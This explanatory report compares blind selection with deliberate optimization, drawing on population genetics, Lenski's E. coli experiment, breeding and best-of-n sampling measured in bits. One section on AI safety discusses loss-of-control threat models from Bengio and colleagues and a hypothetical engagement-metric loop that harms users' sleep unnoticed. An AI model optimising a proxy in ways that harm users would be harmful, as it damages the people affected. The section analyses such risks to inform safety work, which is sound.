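# How fast and how strong blind selection is compared with deliberate optimization

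## What is blind selection, and how does it differ from deliberate optimization?

Blind selection is a process in which variants arise, some leave more copies than others, and nothing in the process represents a future outcome. Natural selection is the standard example. Competition among firms can work the same way, when companies with better routines grow and the rest shrink, whether or not anybody understands why the routines work. Deliberate optimization is search by a system that represents an outcome, predicts what its options would lead to, and chooses among them on that basis. A person drawing up a budget, an organisation planning a factory, and an AI agent working through a task all do this. In this report, "planner" means any of the three.

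Blind selection and deliberate optimization both produce things that look designed, and it is often hard to tell from the product which one made it. They work in different ways, so they differ in how fast they go, how good their results can get and what they miss.

### The conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that differ. While all three hold, the population evolves. A variant's fitness is the rate at which it leaves copies, relative to its rivals.

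The list specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on by culture as well as by genes. It does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are under selection as long as one divides faster. The "individuals" can be molecules, cells or whole populations. The simplest case that Lewontin discussed was a test-tube experiment by Spiegelman and colleagues, who supplied strands of RNA with a copying enzyme and chemical building blocks. Copying errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a substance that slows copying. With the substance present, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. An hour of unchecked growth at those rates multiplies the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA about 40,000 times, so the mixture adapts to the substance even though nothing in the tube represents it.

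### What "blind" means

The psychologist Donald Campbell extended the scheme from organisms to learning and thought, calling it "blind variation and selective retention". In *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity* (1997), he restated the three theses he had first published in 1960. The first is that every real gain in the fit between a system and its surroundings rests on blind variation and selective retention. The second is that many processes, including vision and reasoning, shorten the search, but earlier blind search produced them. The third is that each shortcut contains its own blind search, which replaces physical exploration or the death of unfit organisms. Campbell called such shortcuts "vicarious". An animal that sees a cliff, for example, can reject the path without taking it.

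Bickhard and Campbell (2003) argue in *Variations in Variation and Selection* that if a process regularly meets some standard, the explanation must be luck, selection, or prior guidance towards the standard. But guidance needs explaining too, and it must have come from luck or earlier selection. Luck explains very little that happens regularly, so selection is left as the main explanation. This seems a good argument about where foresight comes from, but it doesn't make foresight any less real once it exists. A chess player's judgment may go back to mutations in distant ancestors, but the player can still reject a bad move without losing the game first.

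The word "blind" itself has caused a good deal of trouble. Kronfeldner (2010), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings:

- *Undirected*: the chance that a variant arises does not depend on whether it would be useful. This is the biologists' meaning.
- *Random*: all variants are equally likely. Mutation is not blind in this sense, since some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others.
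- *Unjustified*: nobody knows in advance that the variant will work.

The first meaning has an exact test. Let *u* be the probability of a mutation from form A to form a, and *v* the probability of the reverse. Mutation is directed if and only if *u* is greater than *v* *because* a is fitter than A.

Kronfeldner describes directedness as the degree to which the causes of variation are coupled to the causes of selection. Genetic mutation, as textbooks describe it, has zero coupling. Evolution as Lamarck imagined it has 100 per cent coupling, because the environment induces exactly the right change and no selection is needed. Scientific hypotheses fall in between, because a researcher who understands the problem comes up with promising ideas more often than chance would produce them. Campbell could still call these hypotheses blind, but only in the weak sense that the researcher might be wrong.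 Psychologists have tried to quantify this middle ground. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes each idea by its initial probability of coming up, its eventual usefulness, and how much the thinker already knew about that usefulness.

### Six processes in order of foresight

Foresight can affect which variants arise and how they are sorted. The table ranks six processes by how much information about an untried variant each process as a whole can use. One of the six, the A/B test, is a randomised comparison of two versions of a product on live users. Another, gradient training, is the usual way of building AI models, and it adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that improves its score fastest.

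| Process | Source of variants | What sorts them | Foresight about an untried variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation with death | Copying errors | Survival and reproduction | None |
| Breeding | Copying errors and the mixing of parents' genes | A breeder with a type in mind | Offspring will tend to resemble the chosen parents |
| A/B-tested product | Designers' ideas | A metric, measured on users | The designers' guesses |
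| Gradient training | A small change calculated from the score | The same score | Effect of one small step on the score, for the examples at hand |
| Chess program | Legal moves, tried out in memory | An evaluation of the positions reached | Many moves ahead, within the rules of chess |
| Human engineer | Designs on paper, drawing on other people's knowledge | Predicted performance, then tests | Effects of a new design in a world without a rule book |

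The ranking is rough. A breeder is a planner with a clear goal, and comes second from the bottom only because the mutations turn up regardless of what the breeder wants. Gradient training is nearly the reverse case. The score that judges the model also determines the next change, so variation and selection are very tightly coupled, yet the calculation covers a single small step and only what the score measures. (The model that comes out of training may itself be able to plan. That is a fact about the product, and the training procedure can remain as short-sighted as before.)

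The largest change in the table is between gradient training and the chess program, which runs its trials in a model of the world instead of in the world itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a well-known classification of minds around this step in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). It begins with Darwinian creatures, whose behaviour is fixed at birth and which selection tests by killing the failures. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out actions during their lives and repeat the ones that bring rewards, which works well unless an early error is fatal. Popperian creatures first try actions in an inner model, which, as the philosopher Karl Popper put it, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use thinking tools from their culture, above all words, and the engineer is one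 of them.

An inner model is useful only if it holds a lot of information about the outside world, and Dennett insists on asking how that information got there. But a system with such a model can avoid an irreversible mistake it has never made, or make a move now that helps only later.

Deliberate optimization requires both making predictions and using them to compare alternatives. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, adds "Humean" creatures to Dennett's classification. These animals learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. A nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn this without trying out any actions, but nothing suggests that it uses the prediction to compare alternatives.

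Behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. Dennett imagines a child who watches a weaverbird build its nest and then builds an identical one, using the same pieces of grass in the same order. The bird is probably running special-purpose evolved routines, which work as long as its surroundings stay predictable. The child has some idea of what the nest is for and could improvise if the grass ran out.

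### A goal at the top, a blind loop underneath

Many real processes combine blind selection with deliberate optimization. Suppose managers at a video company want revenue and choose watch time as a proxy metric (a measured quantity that takes the place of what people want). They set up an automated system that tests new versions of the product and keeps whichever one people watch longest. The choice of metric is deliberate, because the managers had an outcome in mind and reasoned about how to reach it. The system selects blindly, comparing the watch times of two versions and keeping the version with the higher number, without any representation of an outcome.

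Suppose one version raises watch time because the videos are better, and another raises it by the same amount because users lose track of the hour and sleep less. The loop treats them identically because lost sleep isn't part of the comparison. If versions that reduce sleep tend to score well, the product will drift towards reducing it further each round, even though no one at the company aimed at that and perhaps no one noticed. The company has a goal throughout, but it has no representation of this particular effect. Just as mutation is blind to drought, the process is blind to lost sleep until someone measures it.

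Campbell made a similar point about knowledge. Selection fits things to whatever does the selecting, which may not be what an observer hopes for. He noted that the scheme of variation, selection and reproduction applies as well to the Appalachian churches some of his relatives attended as to science, so a belief's survival does not show that it is true.

Lewontin describes genes in house mice that get into more than their fair share of working sperm. Some of these genes cause sterility in animals that inherit two copies. Competition among sperm favours such a gene even though it harms the mice, and in a small population every animal may end up with two copies, at which point the population dies out. A planner with a model of mouse genetics would foresee this outcome, but it has no effect on selection among sperm beforehand.

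### Speed, strength and steering

"Powerful" is too vague for comparing such processes because it covers at least three properties. *Speed* is how much adaptation happens per cycle (one round of producing variants, testing them and keeping some) or per unit of clock time. *Strength* is how improbable a result the process can reach. *Steering* is how far the process moves the state of the world, including against resistance.

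The usual picture of an optimization process's strength comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* treats natural selection and human intelligence as two cases of the same thing, hitting small targets in a large space of possibilities. For example, randomly rearranging the parts of a car will almost certainly not produce a vehicle. The smaller the share of arrangements that would do as well as the actual car, the stronger the process that found it. One can express that share in bits.

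In Yudkowsky's rough comparison of their speeds, natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything much and millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. These figures are illustrations rather than measurements, and they favour the programmer only on speed. Blind selection produced the cat, which is far more intricate than any machine someone builds in an afternoon. By contrast, the RNA in Spiegelman's tubes adapted very quickly, but the result was only a molecule that copied itself better under one chemical condition.

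Steering is harder to measure, for a reason that the AI researcher Abram Demski has explained. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, distinguishes processes that try many options and put out the best from processes that get a single path through the world, such as a heat-seeking missile. To judge the first kind, one can compare its output with an option drawn at random. To judge the missile, one has to say what would have happened without it, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Strength fits the first sort of measurement and steering the second. (Demski's "selection" is wider than blind selection. It includes search inside a computer or a head, so the chess program's look-ahead counts.)

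A system can have one of these properties with little or none of the other. A thermostat does no searching, yet it holds a room at 20 degrees even with a window open. Demski describes a plant as resembling a very complex thermostat, pursuing complicated ends without containing an explicit target. A chess program searches very powerfully but only moves pieces on a board. Even a strong search can steer the real world badly if it relies on an inaccurate model.

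Blind selection tests candidates by trying them out in the world. Each organism subject to natural selection eats, breeds and alters its surroundings, and each arm of an A/B test reaches actual users. Blind selection therefore changes the world before it finds anything, whereas a planner can discard a thousand bad ideas without affecting anyone else.

### Why the comparison matters for AI safety

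Much work on AI risk assumes that the danger lies in agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicit in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that people risk losing control of an AI system only when it combines three properties: intelligence, meaning knowledge and the ability to reason with it; affordances, the range of actions open to it; and goal-directedness, a lasting preference for some outcomes over others. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but has no affordances. Removing any one property should reduce most categories of loss-of-control risk to a manageable level. They propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals, and restricting its affordances as a second line of defence.

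A strong process without goals would be a counterexample to Bengio and colleagues' claim, or would at least show that keeping goals out of each individual system is not enough. They come close to describing such a process when they compare advanced AI to an invasive species that displaces natives through structural advantages, since an invasive plant can do this without planning. They also note that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for more autonomous AI systems. Still, their claim is about single AI systems and covers "most categories" of risk, so a process running across thousands of products and firms falls largely outside it.

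Whether the video company's loop has a goal depends on how broadly the term is defined. Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness broadly enough that a classifier trained to give one category double weight already has a preference. By that standard, the loop has the goal of increasing watch time, so it is not a counterexample with respect to watch time. It has no preference about sleep in either direction. Harm such as lost sleep would therefore not require an agent that wanted it, only a loop with enough speed, strength and steering to change people's behavior substantially before somebody measured the effect and intervened.

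## How fast does natural selection work?

Biologists can calculate the speed of natural selection better than that of most other kinds of blind selection. The simplest case is a single beneficial mutation, which has to appear, survive while it is rare, and spread through the population. How fast it spreads depends mainly on the selection coefficient, *s*, the mutation's proportional advantage in each generation. If carriers of a mutation leave 3 per cent more offspring than everyone else, *s* is 0.03.

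### From one mutant to the whole population

Yudkowsky works through this example in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, for a population of 100,000. A 3 per cent advantage is large for a mutation, yet the first carrier will probably leave no lasting line of descendants. Carriers have 1.03 offspring on average, but any one of them may have none. If offspring numbers vary at random (following a Poisson distribution), the chance π that the line survives satisfies

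1 − π = e^(−(1 + s)π)

because the line dies out only if every offspring's line does. For small *s* the solution is close to 2*s*, or 6 per cent here. The multiplier depends on how the organism reproduces. Desai and Fisher (2007), in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, put it at 1 in their own model, 2 in the standard one and about 2.8 for cells that divide in two. Once there are roughly 1/*s* carriers, about 33 in this case, bad luck is unlikely to wipe them out.

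A mutation that dies out can occur again, but the wait may be long. Yudkowsky supposes a population of a million and one copying error per hundred million DNA letters in each generation. A given error then occurs about once every hundred generations. If it has a 6 per cent chance of surviving each time, it must occur about 17 times on average before it survives, which takes about 1,700 generations. In a population of 100,000 the wait would be ten times as long. The wait is shorter if many different mutations would help. If *U* is the rate at which beneficial mutations of any kind arise per individual, one that survives appears about every 1/(*NUs*) generations, to within the same multiplier.

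The spread itself is easier to predict. Each generation, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + *s*. It starts at about 1/*N* and has to reach about *N* before the last non-carrier disappears, so it must grow by a factor of *N*². That takes about

2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

A mutation with a selective advantage of *s* = 0.03 takes 768 generations to spread through a population of *N* = 100,000. In a population five times as large it takes only 875, because the time grows with the logarithm of *N*. The mutation needs half of the total time to reach half of the population, and after 200 generations fewer than one individual in 200 carries it.

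Adaptations with several interdependent parts take much longer. Suppose a second mutation gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to individuals that already have the first. When 1 per cent of the population has the first, the second gives an average advantage of only 0.05 per cent, and its chance of surviving is about one in a thousand. The second mutation is unlikely to spread until the first is common, so the parts mostly have to spread one after another.

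### Why speed depends on variation

The geneticist George Price published a more general account of selection in 1970. Let *w* be an individual's number of offspring and *z* any trait, with a bar marking the population average. The change in the average trait over one generation is

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄.

The first term measures selection. It is the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. The second term measures the effect of everything that happens in transmission, including mutation. It is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by how many offspring the parents have. The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for anything one can sort into parents and offspring.

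If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance becomes a variance, and the first term gives the theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher had published in 1930:

gain in average fitness from selection = Var(*w*)/w̄.

Only heritable variance in fitness counts, because an advantage that offspring do not inherit disappears with the parent. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (Weissman and Barton, 2012) uses a logarithmic version of the rule, in which average log fitness rises each generation by the heritable variance in log fitness.

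This explains the slow start of the 3 per cent mutation. When a fraction *p* of the population carries it, the variance in fitness is *p*(1 − *p*)*s*². When half the population carries it, average fitness rises by about 0.02 per cent per generation. The gain is 25 times smaller when 1 per cent carry it, and zero when everyone does. Selection uses up the variation it depends on, so without new mutations, as Desai and Fisher note, fitness differences soon collapse and adaptation stops.

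However, most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, and they make the second term of Price's equation negative. If mutation made offspring 0.02 per cent less fit than their parents on average, it would cancel the gain from the 3 per cent mutation even halfway through that mutation's spread. The losses can also become permanent, because slightly harmful mutations sometimes spread to the whole population by chance. In one simulation in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, 56,255 harmful mutations and 6,387 beneficial ones spread to the whole population over 200,000 generations. The beneficial ones had effects about a hundred times as large, so the harmful ones cancelled only about 8 per cent of the gain. With fewer or weaker beneficial mutations, the gains in the simulated population were too small to offset the harm.

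### Why larger populations help less than expected

Doubling a population doubles the number of mutations that arise in it, so one might expect adaptation to go twice as fast. Desai and Fisher show that this is right only while beneficial mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time. Average fitness then rises by about *NUs*² per generation. Once *NU* exceeds roughly 1/ln(*Ns*), new mutations appear before earlier ones have finished spreading. In an organism that reproduces without sex, two mutations that arise in different individuals cannot both take over, so at least one is lost. The speed becomes approximately

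2*s*² ln(*Ns*)/ln²(*s*/*U*).

With *s* = 0.01, raising the population from a million to a billion makes adaptation only 1.75 times as fast.

The reason is that the future members of such a population will descend from a very small group of its fittest current members. A beneficial mutation in an average individual usually disappears, because the descendants of the fittest will outcompete that individual's descendants anyway. A larger population does help indirectly, because the fittest lineages take longer to replace everyone else, and in the meantime they can acquire further mutations and extend their lead.

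Sex reduces this competition, since parents with different beneficial mutations can have a child with both. Cohen, Kessler and Levine (2004), in *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, simulated a similar process in bacteria that take up stray DNA from their surroundings. The exchange sped up evolution a great deal in populations of intermediate size, but only a little in very small ones, because their members were too alike for swapping genes to matter. It worked like a higher mutation rate, but without the load of harmful mutations.

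Mutations close together on a chromosome still interfere with one another, because recombination rarely separates them. Weissman and Barton estimate that this limits adaptation to about one beneficial mutation spreading through the whole population every 200 generations for each centimorgan, a length of chromosome that recombination splits about once in a hundred generations. The human genome is roughly 3,500 centimorgans long, so its limit would be around 17 such spreads per generation. A greater supply of mutations can raise the limit, but only very slowly. Few species are likely to get near it, since the model has an endless supply of beneficial mutations and no harmful ones.

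### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a much tighter limit. Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) reconstruct his argument in *Substitution load revisited*. A mutation spreads only if non-carriers die, or fail to reproduce, more often than carriers do. Haldane called these extra losses selective deaths. Each generation has about *s*(1 − *p*)*N* of them, where *s* is the selection coefficient, *p* is the mutation's current frequency and *N* is the population size. Over the whole spread they total roughly *N* ln(1/*p*₀), where *p*₀ is the starting frequency. The total doesn't depend on *s*, because a weaker advantage means fewer deaths per generation over more generations.

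For a mutation that starts at one in 10,000, the total is 9.2*N* deaths in an organism with one copy of each gene and typically 18.4*N* in one with two. Haldane used 30*N* as a representative figure. He also guessed that selection could account for a loss of at most 10 per cent per generation over the long run. Each substitution (the complete replacement of one variant by another) would then take 300 generations. Nelson (2015), in *Haldane's Dilemma*, allows at most 500,000 generations since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor, enough for about 1,700 beneficial substitutions in each line. The two species have tens of millions of genetic differences. This gap helped persuade the geneticist Motoo Kimura that most substitutions have no effect on fitness and spread by chance.

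The main reply, from the mathematical geneticist Warren Ewens, was that Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one carrying every beneficial mutation then spreading. When many mutations are spreading at once, no such individual exists. In a population of a million, the fittest member is likely to be about 4.9 standard deviations above the average. If the fittest member's advantage over the average cannot exceed 10 per cent, and *s* is 0.01, a substitution can occur about every 20 generations.

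Matheson and colleagues accept this reply but do not think it settles the matter, because parents can have only so many offspring, which limits the number of selective deaths. Two other geneticists, Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein, calculated that if each adult has *k* offspring on which selection can act, substitutions must be at least ln(1/*p*₀)/ln(*k*) generations apart. Haldane's 10 per cent corresponds to *k* = 1.1, which gives a minimum of 97 generations. With *k* = 2, the minimum is 13.

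Haldane's estimate therefore depends heavily on the share of deaths caused by selection, which he more or less guessed. Matheson and colleagues measured this share in an experiment on 517 genetic types of thale cress, a small weed, under eight growing conditions. Selection accounted for between 8.5 and 95 per cent of deaths, and for more than 10 per cent in nearly all conditions. These were potted plants with many seeds, so the result is weak evidence about mammals. Nelson maintains that Haldane's dilemma still stands for mammals, but his own calculation, which assumes five children per woman, allows a substitution about every ten generations. Selective deaths do limit how fast substitutions can happen, but Haldane's figure of 300 generations looks far too pessimistic.

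### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The best direct measurements come from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population into a flask of fresh broth, in which sugar is the scarce resource. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later revive to compete against its descendants. Barrick (2025), who now runs the experiment, reported in *Return of the coli* that it had restarted at Michigan State University at generation 82,000. By late November 2025, researchers had frozen samples from generation 82,500.

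The team measures fitness by growing two strains in the same flask. The score is the ratio of the two strains' growth over the competition, as Fink and Manhart (2026) explain in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*. A score of 1.7 means the evolved strain doubles 1.7 times for each doubling of its ancestor. Selection can improve a strain's ability to compete in a shared flask without improving how it does alone. *The stagnation paradox* (2021) cites a finding that evolved populations produced fewer cells than the ancestor when each grew separately.

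Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) found in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* that average fitness follows a curve which keeps slowing but has no ceiling:

fitness = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095

where *t* is the number of generations. The formula gives 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.46 after 10,000 and 1.72 after 60,000. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) tested it in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, with more than 1,100 new competitions using nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000 fitness rose by 5.1 per cent. The formula had predicted 3.9 per cent, and a rival formula with a ceiling only 1.3.

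Even so, the bacteria improved about fifty times more slowly per generation over that stretch than in the first 2,000 generations. Wiser and colleagues can reproduce the slowdown by assuming that beneficial mutations compete with one another and that each helps less when a bacterium is already fit. Fitness gains also slowed in yeast, according to *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations*.

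In 2024 the laboratory observed a mutation as it spread. Alexa Morton, who was then doing the daily transfers, describes this in the experiment's online updates. One population had always formed white colonies on test plates, but at generation 80,000 there was one red colony among about a hundred white ones. By generation 80,500 about half were red, and by 80,767 all 54 colonies were. The colour change doesn't affect fitness in the flasks, so it must have spread alongside a beneficial mutation in the same bacteria. A rise that fast requires a fitness advantage of roughly 1 per cent or more.

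The most famous result took much longer. The broth has always contained far more citrate than sugar, but ordinary *E. coli* cannot use citrate when oxygen is present. According to Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025), bacteria in one flask began eating citrate in 2003, after about 31,000 generations. By generation 33,000, their descendants could use all of it and dominated the population.

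*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) investigated the delay. Using citrate well takes at least two mutations, and the first lets a cell take in only a little. The researchers inserted that first mutation into the original ancestor and found an advantage of about 1 per cent, barely large enough to detect. In the early years, mutations that improved growth on sugar gave a larger advantage and would have driven it out. The researchers then inserted it into 23 strains from later in the population's history. It harmed 11 of them, cutting the fitness of five by more than 20 per cent. The first step became viable only after further mutations had removed this harm and competition from other improvements had weakened. The large supply of citrate did not speed this up, because selection acted on the first step's effect on fitness at the time.

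### How much faster is breeding?

People who choose which animals reproduce can produce large changes much sooner. Clamons's *Metaphors for Biology* compares several cases by number of generations. In a Soviet experiment that began in 1952, researchers bred farmed foxes for friendliness towards people. The first four foxes that actively sought human attention were born after six generations, and by the thirtieth generation, half of all pups did. Most modern dog breeds separated within the last 60 to 120 generations. Crop domestication, much of it unplanned, typically took about 1,400 generations, though barley took nearly 10,000.

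Breeders use a special case of Price's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential.

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation, and heritability is the share of that difference that passes to their offspring. If the chosen cows give 10 litres more milk than the average cow and heritability is 0.3, their daughters will give about 3 litres more than that average.

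Breeders get fast results because they let only a small part of each generation reproduce. They also start with existing variation, much of it in genes where neither variant is rare, so they don't have to wait for a mutation to appear and slowly begin to spread. But even breeders have difficulty selecting for several traits at once. Nelson gives the example of a cattle breeder who wants more milk, more meat and more calves. If one animal in ten meets each standard, and the traits are independent, only one in a thousand meets all three.

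Natural selection can be intense enough to change a population as fast as a lot of deliberate breeding does. When soot blackened the trees around Manchester during the industrial revolution, birds ate the pale peppered moths that now stood out, and the population went from mostly pale to mostly dark in 47 generations.

### What sets the pace

The formulas show how much each factor matters, and the factors differ a good deal.

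| Factor | Effect of doubling it |
|---|---|
| Cycle length | The same adaptation takes twice as much clock time |
| Heritable variance in fitness | Selection raises average fitness twice as much per generation |
| Selection coefficient | A mutation is twice as likely to survive and spreads in half the time; if beneficial mutations are rare, adaptation goes four times as fast |
| Supply of useful mutations | Adaptation goes twice as fast if they are rare, but only slightly faster if many already compete |

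Cycle length varies far more between species than most of the other factors do. The 768 generations in Yudkowsky's example would take less than four months in Lenski's flasks, but about 23,000 years in a species with a new generation every 30 years.

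## How much can one round of selection achieve?

Population genetics formulas give the time a variant takes to spread, but not how large an improvement it is. Comparing how much selection achieves in bacteria, cattle and computer programs requires a common unit, usually the bit.

### Counting in bits

A result takes *k* bits to find if one candidate in 2^*k* is at least as good. One in 1,024 is 10 bits, one in a million is about 20, and each further bit halves the share of candidates that are good enough. Yudkowsky proposed this measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He points out that most optimization processes produce results far less likely than one in a trillion, so the logarithm keeps the numbers manageable.

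The measure depends on a ranking of the outcomes and on a baseline, which is the probability of each outcome before selection. In blind selection, fitness or a metric supplies the ranking, so nobody needs to prefer any outcome. MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with eight outcomes. If they are equally likely, reaching the second best counts as 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good, and reaching the best counts as 3 bits.

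A single result can also score well by luck. Half of all random draws land in the top half, and so earn at least one bit, although nothing selected them. To measure a process, it is better to compare everything it might produce with the baseline. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability of outcome *y* before selection and *q*(*y*) the probability after it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of odds, is

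D = Σ *q*(*y*) log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)).

D is measured in bits if the logarithms are base two and in nats if they are natural, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. If selection keeps one in 2^*k* of the original possibilities and doesn't change the relative odds among those it keeps, D is exactly *k* bits.

### Picking the best of *n*

The simplest round of selection is to draw *n* candidates at random and keep the best. AI developers do this with language models. The model writes *n* answers to a question, a scoring program rates them, and the user sees only the highest-rated one.

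To work out how much this achieves, replace each candidate by its percentile *u*, running from 0 for the worst possible candidate to 1 for the best. A random candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of *n* falls below *u* only if all *n* candidates do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. Putting these odds into the formula for D gives

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats.

For *n* = 1,000 that is 5.9 nats, or about 8.5 bits. This is less than the 10 bits of a one-in-a-thousand result because, about 37 per cent of the time, the best of a thousand random candidates is not in the top thousandth of all possible candidates.

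This formula is only an upper limit, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers on language models have treated it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Picking the best of 1,000 makes the good answer almost certain, which amounts to just under 1 bit, and more draws can't raise this above 1 bit. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice in the batch. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ nats. For a batch of 1,000, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.01 nats if each answer has a probability under about one in 200 million. Long passages of text can easily be that improbable, unlike the answers to a yes-or-no question.

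Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of *n* random draws beats a new one at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time. The table gives both limits and the expected gain in a trait that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve).

| Candidates | Most bits gained | Highest chance of beating a fresh draw | Expected gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 67% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 91% | 1.54 |
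| 100 | 5.2 | 99% | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 99.9% | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.5 | 99.9999% | 4.86 |

Suppose scores on an exam average 500, with a standard deviation of 100. The best of ten candidates will score about 654 on average, the best of a thousand 824, and the best of a million 986. Choosing the best of ten therefore gains 154 points over the average, but raising the top score by a similar amount, from 824 to 986, takes another 999,000 candidates.

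For large *n* the gain grows roughly as √(2 ln *n*), although at *n* = 1,000 this formula is still about half a standard deviation too high. Returns diminish because the bell curve thins out faster and faster. Candidates more than two standard deviations above the average are 7 times rarer than those more than one above it, while candidates more than five above are 110 times rarer than those more than four above.

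Even this gain may not fully carry over to the next round. If a breeder picks each parent as the best of 1,000 for a trait with a heritability of 0.3, the breeder's equation predicts that their offspring will average about one standard deviation above the old average, rather than 3.24.

### Many small rounds beat one large one

Selection can get around diminishing returns by stopping early, copying the winner with new variations, and selecting again. With a budget of 1,000 candidates, a single round gains at most 8.5 bits, while ten rounds of 100 could gain up to 52 bits. The formula gives its highest total, about 234 bits, for 200 rounds of five, although each round adds only about 1.2 bits.

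The biologist Richard Dawkins made the difference famous in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). He imagined a monkey at a typewriter with 26 capital letters and a space bar, trying to produce a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters, so there are 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40. Finding the right one takes about 133 bits. A computer that had tried ten million strings a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried fewer than one in 10^15 of them.

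Dawkins then wrote a program that starts with a random string, makes many copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy closest to the target phrase, and repeats the process from that copy. One run reached the phrase in 43 generations, gaining an average of about 3 bits per generation. At the ceiling rate for best-of-1,000, 16 rounds would be enough, with 16,000 candidates in all. An actual run with 1,000 copies per round would probably need more rounds, because copying errors also spoil letters that are already right.

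The program succeeds only because it rewards partial matches and passes them on. If it rewarded only the complete phrase, the copies in each round would almost certainly tie at zero, and the program would be choosing among them at random. If it rewarded partial matches but began each round with fresh random strings, sixteen rounds would be equivalent to a single draw of 16,000 strings, which would yield at most 12.5 bits.

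Dawkins warned that his weasel program is misleading in one way, because it judges strings by their resemblance to a distant target and natural selection has no such target. In nature, selection favours a partial result only if it helps the organism survive or reproduce when it arises. Lenski's bacteria took about 31,000 generations to begin eating citrate, partly because the first step towards it gave them so little benefit.

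### The dispute over a speed limit

How many bits can a species gain per generation? Published answers run from a fraction of a bit to thousands.

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, gave one of the earliest estimates of how fast selection accumulates information. He defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic make-up would arise by chance. He argued that the rate of gain is proportional to the fitness a population loses while better variants replace worse ones. He put this loss at 0.199, which converts to about 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, animals would have gained about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began. Kimura used Haldane's figure of one substitution every 300 generations, so his estimate is probably too low for the same reasons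 as Haldane's.

Robert Worden, a researcher at University College London, derived a limit in 1995 from the number of offspring. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates it. If each pair has *N* offspring on average, the long-run gain is at most about

log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation.

If each pair of parents has *N* children, an average of two survive to breed in a stable population, so one round of selection can provide at most log₂(*N*/2) bits. Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of parents with 16 children, for which the limit is 3 bits. With four children, the limit is 1 bit.

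Worden counts only information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. A species that goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue has gained one bit, and so has a species whose spread of weights halves. All traits share one limit on how much information can be gained, so improving eyesight leaves less room for improving immunity. Worden concludes that the human brain, which grew rapidly over about two million years, can contain very little new design, and that language must have developed mostly from abilities other primates already had.

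The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999, and repeated it in a textbook in 2003. His model has a genome of *G* sites, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good sites. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains roughly one bit per generation if new variation comes only from mutation, and on the order of √*G* bits if parents also mix their genes. For a genome of 100 million bits, Worden's figure for humans, √*G* is 10,000.

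In a random population, the number of good sites averages *G*/2, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. Removing the lower half of a bell curve raises its average by 0.8 standard deviations, which here is 0.4√*G* good sites. Mating then shuffles the survivors' genes into new combinations, which restores much of the lost spread before the next round.

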